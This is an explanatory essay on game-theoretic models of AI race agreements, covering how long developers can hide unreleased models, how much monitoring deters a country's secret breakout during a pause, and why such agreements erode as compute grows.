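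The faster AI progresses, the more capability growth a given lag can hide. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tests public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If, for illustration, some measure of capability doubled every four months, a 42-day lag would hide growth of about 27%, a 105-day lag growth of about 80%, and a lag of ten months, like o1's, more than a fivefold increase. A disclosure deadline that is tight enough today could become much too loose if progress speeds up.

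Buck expected the lag between developing a model and releasing it to stay short in the near term, because competition would keep companies from withholding a leading model for long. He guessed that a job inside a leading AI company would give him about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the staff he asked gave similar estimates. But he expected the lag to grow if one company pulled clearly ahead, since it would face less pressure to release. The accounts Mills gathered suggest that releases are also being delayed because companies are struggling to make their best models safe enough. If so, lags could lengthen at several companies at once, even if none of them has a secure lead.

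AI researchers also expect more secrecy. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs. Rivals would then see a steady flow of new products that revealed little about the developer's real capability.

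### Why must disclosure cover unreleased models?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model brings its developer nothing until release. That assumption limits the gain from secrecy, because a developer that cheats by delaying release also waits longer to profit. But real developers can use a hidden model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because companies use their best systems to speed up the research behind the next ones. A developer that did this could build a lead faster than the game's speed limit allows, and could keep the source of the lead secret indefinitely. The tolerable lag would then probably be shorter than L*.

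Fudenberg and Koh's other simplification, that hidden models cause no danger, has the opposite effect. Mills attributes several serious incidents to unreleased models, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Cheating is less attractive if a secret advance can cause a disaster before it earns anything. But the advance can also endanger everyone else before they know there is anything to respond to.

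An agreement that counted only released models would let each developer decide how long the lag lasts. Model 2 would never have appeared in such a count. Even a released model can fail to show what its developer has. Fable 5, for example, passes high-risk requests, such as certain questions about biology or cybersecurity, to a weaker model. To keep the lag below L*, the parties would have to report new models while they were still internal, including what those models can do without the public version's restrictions. Current laws only partly cover internal use.

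Outsiders would still need a way to judge those reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that follows a developer's research from within. They argue that firms could gain by committing to such openness, because it would let them sustain pacing in more situations.

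A small-scale version of this arrangement already exists. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluator extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance. A pacing agreement might still work with redactions like these, because rivals need to know how capable a hidden model is, not how to build it, though they would have to trust the evaluator's assessment.

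## How much monitoring deters a secret advance, and for how long?

In the game with hidden models, a firm that breaks the agreement reveals the breach when it releases a new model. A country that secretly continues development during a pause may never release anything, so its rival must look for evidence, which costs money and may come too late. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much monitoring two countries would need and whether they would pay for it.

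Two countries, one six months ahead of the other in AI, agree to a 36-month pause that begins once AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue safety research, so the gap stays at six months as long as both comply.

### What does a country gain by cheating?

Each country assigns a value of 1 to its survival and 4 to strategic control, meaning the upper hand over its rival. An AI disaster would destroy both. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half of the strategic control, worth 2. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances alone and 40% if both race. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, while pausing reduces it by 0.2.

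| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival fails to answer (breakout) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and each gets 1.0. Pausing together would give each 1.5 more, of which 0.9 comes from the lower chance of disaster and 0.6 from lower costs. Gan chose all these values for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control.

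To escape the dilemma, the leader proposes a monitoring intensity, *m*, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides in secret whether to keep the agreement. When one country advances alone, monitoring produces truthful evidence at random moments, *m* times a month on average. If the first evidence arrives within the response window, *w*, the other country restarts its own development and the two are in an ordinary race. Otherwise, the breakout succeeds.

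### How likely must detection be?

The chance that monitoring finds nothing in *w* months is exp(−*mw*). A country that cheats therefore gets 3.2 with that probability and 1.0 otherwise. It has already paid for the monitoring, so that cost does not affect its choice. Cheating does not pay if

exp(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − exp(−*mw*)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves exp(−*mw*) × 2.2 ≤ 1.5, and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

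*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is by comparing what a successful breakout adds to the value of racing (2.2) with what a joint pause adds (1.5). A shorter window requires more monitoring, because the evidence has to arrive sooner.

Each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, since that is all it gains from pausing instead of racing. Monitoring costs each country 27 per unit of intensity in the baseline, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. Monitoring at that level deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

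At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so a monitoring intensity of 0.0319 findings a month is enough to deter a secret advance. At that intensity, finding a breach would take 31 months on average, and the chance of finding it within the window is only 32%. That chance deters cheating because a timely finding lowers a country's payoff by 1.5, while a successful breakout raises it by 0.7.

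The randomness matters because a country that knew inspectors came every 31 months could start cheating just after a visit and overtake its rival long before the next one.

A 32% chance of detection also means that a country that attempts a breakout has a 68% chance of success. If it succeeds, the country that kept its word gets a payoff of 0.6 instead of 2.5. In equilibrium no one attempts a breakout, but at the threshold a potential cheat expects to do equally well by cheating or complying, so a government that wanted control slightly more than its rival supposed, or that overestimated its chances, might go ahead.

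Negotiators could set a stricter standard by requiring enough monitoring to keep the chance of a successful breakout below some level β. The monitoring rate must then reach ln(1/β)/*w*. With a 12-month window, a 10% standard requires 0.192 findings a month, which is six times the rate required for deterrence and about three and a half times what the countries would pay for. They would not pay for even a 50% standard, which requires 0.0578 findings a month. If they spent the most that either would accept, a breakout at the start would still have a 51% chance of success. They would pay for a 10% standard only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes. The baseline agreement therefore offers little protection if deterrence fails.

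### Why does the window shrink?

The window depends on how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Gan sets this at 12 months, even though the follower is only six months behind. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

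If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time is

ln(1 + *u*)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Suppose the follower had been keeping pace with the leader until then. If diffusion supplied about 80% of its progress, *u* is about 3.9, and catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. If it relied entirely on its own research, catching up would take no longer than the lead itself.

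But the later the follower cheats, the faster it can do research. In the model, compute (the stock of chips and data centres) doubles every six months, even during the pause, when it can still serve customers and support safety research. Quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so the speed at which the follower can do research doubles every year. If it cheats in month 24, it starts from the same distance behind but can do research four times as fast as at the beginning. The catch-up time falls by only about half, because much of the early progress comes from diffusion, which does not speed up with compute.

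| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The value of racing stays at 1.0. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries prefer racing to paying for enough monitoring. This is the clock in the paper's title. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal it, because the gap between those models has not changed.

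A fixed deadline for detecting breaches could therefore become useless during a pause. Detecting a breach within ten months would leave two months to spare at the start of the pause, but if the breach began in month 12, the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the deadline. An agreement could instead shorten the deadline as compute grows, or schedule an earlier end to the pause.

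Cheaper monitoring would make the agreement last longer. At half the baseline cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up, and the game no longer applies. At double the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than they have even at the start, so they never reach an agreement.

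A slow response shortens the agreement. The window is the catch-up time minus the time a country needs to restart, and the baseline assumes that restarting takes no time. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month and at month 10.9 if it takes two, so each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Faster compute growth or more evenly matched rivals would also end it sooner.

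Countries can also extend the agreement by making the pause itself safer. In the baseline, the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. Gan considers an agreement that commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, with inspectors to check that it does. In a separate simulation of AI development, this lowers the chance of a disaster from 2.3% to 1.6% when both countries keep a 36-month pause. Gan applies this 32% reduction to the game's 10% chance of disaster, which lowers it to 6.8% and raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and the countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

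Applying the simulated cut to the game is not rigorous, because Gan chose the 10% figure rather than simulating it. But the direction of the effect seems right, and checking the safety research could raise the unit cost of monitoring by up to 27% before the extra months disappeared.

An agreement that lasted 18.9 months might still provide much of the benefit of a longer one. In the simulation, the chance of a disaster is 80% if both countries race from the start, 27% after a 12-month joint pause and 7% after a 24-month pause. These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country develops AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country's development remains dangerous until it also reaches that level, the chance of disaster after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

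### Would the other country really restart?

Monitoring deters cheating only if the country that finds a breach will act on it. By then, it has already paid for the monitoring and its rival is advancing. In the baseline, restarting its own development is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so it restarts. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control. That half is worth 2 and the chance of avoiding disaster is 60%, so the expected gain is 1.2. But it also adds 0.6 in development spending and raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, which lowers expected survival value by 0.2.

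If racing were dangerous enough, the threat to restart the race would not be credible. With the other inputs unchanged, a country would rather wait than resume racing once the chance of disaster in a race rose above about 53%. Its rival would know this, so even certain detection would not deter the rival from a breakout that was still worth more to it than the pause. Greater danger encouraged restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, but in Gan's it can also discourage the country that is supposed to respond from doing so.

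The simulated risks are high enough to cause this problem. When Gan replaces the game's milder baseline figures with them, the leader at first would rather wait than respond to a breach. Safety research gradually makes a race easier to survive, and the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. In this version, the countries could not sustain a pause when they most needed to start one.

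The opposite problem arises in a simulation where racing carries a lower, 28% chance of disaster. The threat to resume racing is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan describes the baseline risks as the stakes that governments perceive, which is a reasonable way to model their choices. But the figure of 18.9 months then depends on governments believing that racing is dangerous enough to justify a pause, but not so dangerous that they would be unwilling to resume it.

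### How firm are the dates?

Even when monitoring is affordable and the threat is credible, the countries may still race. A country that expects the other to advance gets a payoff of 1.0 by advancing too. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 when it detects the other's advance in time and 0.6 when it does not. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium at every level of monitoring, as it does at every deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's game.

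The game also covers only one round of decisions, at one review date. Repeated renewals, which it leaves out, could make cooperation easier. But cooperation may be harder if both countries can foresee when the agreement will collapse. The payoff of 2.5 assumes the pause lasts to its planned end. If both countries expected a collapse in month 19, they would presumably value the agreement less in month 6, and it might collapse sooner.

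Other simplifications make the dates optimistic. The game assumes that disasters happen only at the end of the round and that governments don't discount later losses. If disasters could happen sooner, or if governments did discount later losses, late detection would hurt a cheating government less, and deterrence would need more monitoring. Gan therefore treats the dates as the latest possible for the chosen inputs. The game also leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race between two countries that had both complied. Its monitoring cost includes only resources, not the military secrets that inspections might expose.

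The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond at any point in the pause. If that window also shrank as compute grew, it would become shorter than the leader's window, and cooperation would end at month 12.4. This calculation assumes that a leader's breakout becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as full-speed development makes in the first 12 months.

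The most doubtful assumption may be that overtaking a paused rival wins strategic control. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader during the pause. But the leader restarts on schedule in month 36 and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6, because by then the follower has lost the benefit of diffusion and its own research is much slower than the leader's. A breakout is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it to coerce its rival.

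Control may also be worth less than Gan assumes, if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that a winner could dominate its rivals. If control were worth at most twice as much as survival, instead of four times, and the other inputs stayed the same, a breakout would not be tempting and the agreement would need no monitoring.

### Could a five-year pause hold?

Gan presents the clock as a test for Plan A, a proposal for a much longer pause. Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that holds off superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in the announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in their scenario without decisive action by the two governments.

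The plan's main verification requirement is what the AI Futures Project calls "total research transparency", under which developers publish all their AI research so that other countries can understand what is happening and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the most advanced ones. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which they could destroy each other's computing facilities.

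The pause runs from 2035 to 2040 and begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts. According to Gan, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, write that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. They report that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

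With Gan's baseline inputs, cooperation would end less than a third of the way through a five-year pause. With matched safety research, it would still end before the halfway point. Extending Gan's equations to later dates gives a catch-up time of about two months by month 48. A country that needed two months to restart would then have no time to respond, regardless of what monitoring cost.

But the follower in these calculations secretly uses all the compute it would normally devote to research. Plan A's inspectors would try to prevent this. If they could see everything in the declared data centres, a secret project would have only the 1% or so of compute that remained hidden. Since compute doubles every six months in the model, a project with one hundredth of the compute is about 40 months behind one that can use it all. That would move the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to about month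 59. By then the scheduled restart would be too close for a breakout to succeed.

This result depends heavily on how much compute escapes inspection. If 10% stayed hidden, the gain would be only about 20 months, and cooperation would end around month 39. The calculation also assumes that the hidden share stays constant. If inspectors controlled new chips well enough to stop the hidden stock from growing, secret projects would no longer limit how long cooperation could last. The risk that a country would openly seize its declared data centres and resume training would still limit it, because the others would notice at once but would have less and less time to respond.

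Plan A also differs from Gan's game in ways that could make cheating easier. Public research would narrow the gap between the countries, so a secret project would have less catching up to do. The plan makes AI more capable by adding compute rather than improving algorithms, because algorithms spread to secret projects more easily than chips do. If the stock of chips also keeps growing during the pause, an open breach becomes more dangerous each year.

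The threat of destruction lowers the chance of detection needed for deterrence, because it would punish a cheat more severely than a renewed race would. If a timely finding left the cheat with a payoff of zero instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would deter it, compared with 32% in the baseline. The other country would still have to be willing to carry out the threat, which could mean starting a war.

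The Plan A scenario does not fully test whether both sides would choose to comply. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a United States that makes only good choices and other countries that try to thwart it when they have reason to. In Gan's game, by contrast, either country cheats if it would benefit from doing so.

Plan A also depends on technology that is not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown might be easier to verify than a pause with the data centres still running, but each country would give up the income and services its data centres provide. In Gan's terms, the pause would be worth less to both countries, and they would pay less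 to monitor it.

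## How do scaling gains and competitive pressure change the disclosure required?

The three games have different requirements. In the game where firms stop for good, news of a stop must spread faster than ω* to rule out endless racing. In the pacing game, firms can conceal new models for at most L* before pacing becomes unsustainable. In the game between two countries, deterring a secret breakout during a pause requires monitoring of at least ξ/*w*.

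The numbers are not comparable across models. A lag of 15 units in one game and 0.27 in another come from different assumptions about profits, danger and patience, so their ratio does not measure how much more delay the first game allows. The models can still be compared on whether each requirement rises or falls when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

In the table below, a tighter requirement means faster news, a shorter deployment lag, more monitoring or an earlier end to the agreement. The baseline lag of 15 comes from Fudenberg and Koh, and the results for compute and the leader's share of control come from *Agreements Have a Clock*. The other changed values are new calculations from the papers' formulas. The two approximate months also rely on interpolation between Gan's published dates.

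| Requirement | Input changed | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest average news lag | Scaling gain α, 0.5 to 0.6 | 15 | 10.8 | Tighter |
| Longest average news lag | Discount rate r, 0.1 to 0.2 | 15 | 7.5 | Tighter |
| Longest average news lag | Hazard λ, 1 to 1.5 | 15 | 25 | Looser |
| Longest average news lag | Competitive erosion β, 0.25 to 0.5 | 15 | 20 | Looser |
| Longest deployment lag | Scaling gain α, 2 to 2.2 | 0.27 | 0.14 | Tighter |
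| Longest deployment lag | Discount rate r, 3 to 3.3 | 0.27 | 0.24 | Tighter |
| Longest deployment lag | Hazard λ, 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.46 | Looser |
| Longest deployment lag | Competitive erosion β, 1 to 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.32 | Looser |
| Longest deployment lag | Speed of safety progress g, 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.83 | Looser |
| Month when cooperation ends | Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 18.9 | 10.9 | Tighter |
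| Month when cooperation ends | Leader's share of control in a race, 50% to 55% | 18.9 | 10.8 | Tighter |
| Month when cooperation ends | Value of strategic control, 4 to 5 | 18.9 | About 14 | Tighter |
| Month when cooperation ends | Chance of disaster in a race, 40% to 50% | 18.9 | About 28 | Looser |
| Findings needed per month at the start | Follower has as much compute as the leader | 0.032 | 0.087 | Tighter |

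### Why do larger scaling gains require faster disclosure?

In the stopping game, the longest average lag is 1/ω*, or (λ − α + β)/(rα). The derivatives of ω* show how the required news rate responds to each input:

∂ω*/∂α = r(λ + β)/(λ − α + β)²

∂ω*/∂r = α/(λ − α + β)

∂ω*/∂λ = ∂ω*/∂β = −rα/(λ − α + β)²

Since λ is greater than α in this game, every denominator is positive. The required news rate therefore rises with the scaling gain and the discount rate, and falls with the hazard and competitive erosion.

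A firm benefits from the scaling gain, α, only while it is racing, because it no longer grows once it stops. At the baseline threshold, racing forever and stopping first are both worth 1.18. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the value of racing forever to 1.33 but leaves the value of stopping first unchanged. Disclosure must then be faster to make stopping worthwhile, so the longest disclosure lag that still does so falls to 10.8 units.

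In the pacing game, firms keep growing when they cooperate, so a larger scaling gain makes pacing more valuable too. But it helps a racing firm more. With a constant hazard between the two cutoffs, the condition for L* simplifies to

L* = ln[β(1 − g)(r − g(α − β)) / (((1 − g)α − λ)(r − α + β + λ))] / (r − α + βg + λ)

The term (1 − g)α − λ is the extra growth from racing while the rival paces, minus the hazard. Raising the scaling gain α by 10%, from 2 to 2.2, increases this term from 0.25 to 0.35 and nearly halves L*, the time for which firms can hide their models, from 0.27 to 0.14.

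With the other inputs fixed, L* falls to zero when α reaches 2.5, and firms can sustain pacing at any lag when α is 1.5 or less. Negotiators who know only that α is between 1.5 and 2.5 cannot tell whether they need a very strict deadline or almost none, which is a reason to set deadlines with a wide margin.

The scaling gain is proportional, so a large market does not guarantee a large gain. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output sets the price. Better technology lowers a firm's costs. In one example with a constant hazard of 0.5, the highest price any customer would pay is five times the firms' initial unit cost, and the race can continue for up to 0.59 units of time. If that price were nine times the initial cost, the firms would not race at all, because their margins would already be so wide that lower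 costs would add proportionally little to profits. AI developers may be different if a more capable model opens new markets instead of just lowering the cost of serving existing ones.

### Why can more danger and more harm from rivals help?

In the stopping game, the more a firm loses when its rival advances, the less closely it needs to watch that rival. Doubling this erosion, β, from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the value of racing forever by 23%, from 1.18 to 0.91, but lowers the value of stopping first at the old threshold news rate by only 15%, to 1.00. The second drop is smaller because a firm that stops first suffers erosion only until its rival hears the news and stops too, while in an endless race erosion continues for as long as the firms survive. Stopping first is now better than racing at the old threshold, so the longest lag at which it is worthwhile rises to 20 units.

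A higher hazard has the same effect for the same reason. The lag depends only on the sum of λ and β, so raising either by 0.25 adds 5 units to the lag, and raising the hazard from 1 to 1.5 allows a lag of 25.

In the pacing game, with more erosion, a rival that discovers cheating and starts racing takes a larger share of the cheat's profit. Erosion also makes the cheat's lead more valuable, but the harm from retaliation matters more in this example, so L* rises from 0.27 to 0.32 when β rises from 1 to 1.2. If β were 0.5 or less, no lag would be short enough to deter cheating, because firms that barely affect each other's profits can do little to punish each other by racing.

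The hazard matters even more, so evidence that convinced both developers the danger was greater could help sustain an agreement as much as a much stricter reporting deadline would, at least in the middle range of hazard.

Impatience makes agreements harder to sustain because much of the reward for restraint comes later. Doubling the discount rate in the stopping game halves both the value of a safe future, from 10 to 5, and the longest delay in news under which the agreement holds. A company that expects to run out of money soon, or a government that cares mainly about the next election, would need faster news than a more patient one.

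In the pacing game, faster safety progress weakens a firm's incentive to pace by making racing less dangerous, because capability does not get as far ahead of safety. But it also strengthens that incentive by reducing the growth the firm gives up by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first when the hazard rises at a steady or slowing rate with capability's distance above the safety threshold, so in that case faster safety progress never shrinks the range of conditions in which pacing can hold. Even so, racing can remain an equilibrium when the hazard rises in proportion to that distance, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

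### What does competitive pressure mean?

People who say that competition makes AI developers race may mean that a rival's advance takes customers from a developer, that getting ahead brings a large reward, or that the competitors are so close that a small advance changes who leads. Competitive erosion, β, measures only the harm from a rival's advance. The reward for getting ahead is part of the scaling gain, α, in Fudenberg and Koh's games and part of the value of strategic control in Gan's.

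The harm and the reward usually rise together, because the customers one developer loses often go to another. In Fudenberg and Koh's contest for shares of a prize, a sharpness parameter determines how strongly a technological lead affects those shares. Each firm gets half regardless of its technology when sharpness is zero, but a firm with even a small lead wins most of the prize when sharpness is high. When the firms are level, a unit of progress raises a firm's profit by the prize's growth rate plus half the sharpness, and a unit of progress by its rival lowers that profit by half the sharpness. A sharper contest therefore raises α and β by equal amounts.

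Suppose the prize grows by 0.25 per unit of technology and sharpness is 0.5. For level firms, α is then 0.5 and β is 0.25, as in the baseline for ω*. Doubling the sharpness raises α to 0.75 and β to 0.5. The longest average lag then falls from 15 to 10, whereas it would have risen to 20 if only β had increased. The calculation is exact for exponential profits but only approximate for the contest, because the formula for ω* assumes that α and β stay constant, and the firms' shares change when one pulls ahead.

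The same reversal happens in the pacing game. Raising α from 2 to 2.2 and β from 1 to 1.2 reduces L* from 0.27 to about 0.21, although the increase in β alone would have raised it to 0.32. These equal increases leave the hazard at which pacing first becomes possible at 0.5, but raise the hazard above which concealment stops mattering from 1.0 to 1.1, so timely disclosure is necessary over a wider range of hazards.

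Erosion cancels the effect of a larger scaling gain only if it rises much more than the gain. In the stopping game, β must rise by 2.5 times as much as α to keep the longest lag at 15. In the pacing game, it must rise by about 2.4 times as much to keep L* at 0.27 when α goes from 2 to 2.2. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's examples of competition comes close to that. In the contest for a prize, the two rise equally. In the Cournot example, as long as the firms are level, a rival's advance always lowers a firm's payoff by half as much as an equal advance of its own would raise it. Fiercer competition for customers therefore probably calls for faster disclosure, even though greater erosion on its own allows slower disclosure.

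Disclosure also cannot remove all the effects of a sharper contest, because a higher sharpness raises the ceiling on how far firms may race even if each sees immediately when the other stops. In an example where the prize grows by 0.3 and the hazard starts at 0.2, the ceiling is about 1.0 unit of technology at a sharpness of 0, 3.5 at 1 and 4.7 at 2. Firms that want to stop earlier would need to change what they gain by racing, perhaps by sharing some of the profits.

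In Gan's game, raising the value of strategic control from 4 to 5 increases both what a country gains from a successful breakout, compared with a joint pause (from 0.7 to 1.05), and what its victim loses (from 1.9 to 2.35). The shortest response window for which both countries would pay for enough monitoring rises from 6.9 months to about 8.1, and cooperation ends around month 14 instead of month 18.9.

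A still larger prize does not keep shortening the agreement. If control were worth 20, the countries would need a window of only about 6.7 months, slightly less than in the baseline. Each country keeps half of the control under a joint pause, so a larger prize also gives it more reason to avoid a disaster and pay for monitoring. The monitoring needed for a 12-month window still rises, from 0.032 findings a month to 0.080, but the countries would be willing to pay for it.

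### What changes when the rivals are close?

A close race gives each side less time to respond. In Gan's baseline case, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. Those ideas help less as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up. A follower that does more of its own research maintains its speed near the end, so it catches up sooner.

Gan varies how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas rather than its own research, while keeping the follower six months behind and its initial speed constant. If the leader's ideas supply 61% of the follower's progress, catching up takes 9.1 months and cooperation ends in month 8.0. At 41%, catching up takes 7.6 months and cooperation ends in month 2.5. A follower that relies entirely on its own research catches up in 6.0 months, which is too short for an agreement to begin at the baseline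 monitoring cost. It would need half the leader's compute to do this, whereas in the baseline its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even without using the leader's ideas. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times the baseline monitoring, or 0.087 findings a month instead of 0.032. The countries would not pay for that much at the baseline cost, but they could begin an agreement if monitoring cost half as much. Between unequal rivals, cheaper monitoring only makes an agreement last longer.

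A larger lead in capability can make up for a smaller lead in compute. If no ideas flowed between the countries, the leader would need to be at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half the leader's compute, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. Comparing only the countries' best models would not distinguish these cases, so disclosure has to cover compute as well.

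The problem is worse when the countries have equal capability. Any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so if any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. An agreement is possible only if a country needs a substantial lead to gain a decisive advantage. Gan measures this lead by the progress a country would make at full speed from the start of the period. If six months of such progress were decisive, the countries could never begin an agreement. If the decisive lead were nine months, cooperation would last until month 5.7, and if it were eighteen, until month 22.8.

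There is no obvious way to measure how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. That makes agreements between equals particularly uncertain, because two governments could agree on every fact inspectors reported and still disagree about whether they had time to respond.

The distance between rivals can also affect the reward for advancing. In Fudenberg and Koh's contest for a prize, suppose the sharpness is 1 and the prize grows by 0.3. A firm two units ahead of its rival has a scaling gain of 0.42 and loses 0.12 when the rival advances by one unit. If the rival draws level, those figures rise to 0.80 and 0.50. A leader that loses its lead therefore has both a higher α and a higher β, which together call for faster disclosure, and it also has less time.

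Unequal stakes can make an agreement harder to sustain even when the response window is the same. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from a joint pause and be more tempted to break out. Cooperation would then end in month 10.8, or in month 2.9 if the leader expected 60%. If the leader expected only 45%, cooperation would last until month 25.7. The amount of monitoring an agreement needs depends on the party that expects less from it, so giving that party a larger share of the benefits might replace some inspection.

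The growth rate of compute strongly affects when cooperation ends for all these rivals. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end in month 10.9. If a secret project still gains compute just as quickly, stretching the period of rapid AI development from 18 months to 36 delays the end only slightly, from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, or doubling every 10.5 months. The estimate may measure compute by its cost, in which case actual capacity would grow faster as computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI also thought that training compute might still grow fivefold a year, or double about every 5.2 months. Gan assumes a rate between these two. A secret project could shift more of an existing stock to training, so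 an agreement should probably set its deadlines using the fivefold rate until inspectors can limit that shift.

Governments can lengthen the response window in other ways. Gan calculates that cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would increase its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the flow of the leader's ideas would increase it to 14.9 months. The first change could represent limits on chips, and the second could represent better security against theft.

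These effects on the window matter even if governments do not trust estimates of each other's motives. The stricter standard, which keeps the chance of a successful breakout below 10%, does not depend on the value of control, the danger of a race or how much either country benefits from a pause. It requires about 0.52 findings a month for a follower with equal compute, compared with 0.19 for the baseline follower. Close rivals and fast-growing compute therefore require more monitoring under either standard, while the danger of a race and the value of control matter only when the goal is deterrence.

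### When does danger stop helping?

A higher chance of disaster in a race makes an agreement in Gan's game last longer, but only while the countries are still willing to resume racing. Raising that chance from 40% to 50% shortens the response window they need from 6.9 months to 4.9, and cooperation then ends around month 28. At 53%, the window they need falls to 4.5 months, and cooperation lasts until around month 30.

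At 55%, the agreement collapses, because a country that discovered a breach would get 0.6 by waiting but only 0.55 by restarting its own development. If the race is slightly more dangerous, no amount of monitoring can support an agreement that could otherwise last two and a half years. Governments would struggle to estimate the risk precisely enough to know whether they had crossed this limit.

The danger of advancing alone also matters. Suppose a race still carries a 40% chance of disaster, but the chance when one country advances alone rises from 20% to 30%. A breakout is then worth 2.7 instead of 3.2, and a window of about 2.3 months is enough. Restarting also becomes more attractive compared with waiting, because the other country's advance is already dangerous. If the chance of disaster from advancing alone reached 34%, a country would gain nothing from even an undetected breakout. Showing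 governments that a secret project endangers the country running it could therefore strengthen an agreement without weakening the threat to respond.

In Gan's calculations, cooperation also lasts about two months longer for each percentage point by which the countries reduce the chance of disaster during a joint pause. If they cut it from 10% to 5%, cooperation lasts until month 29.2. Making the pause safer rewards compliance without making either country more reluctant to respond to a breach.

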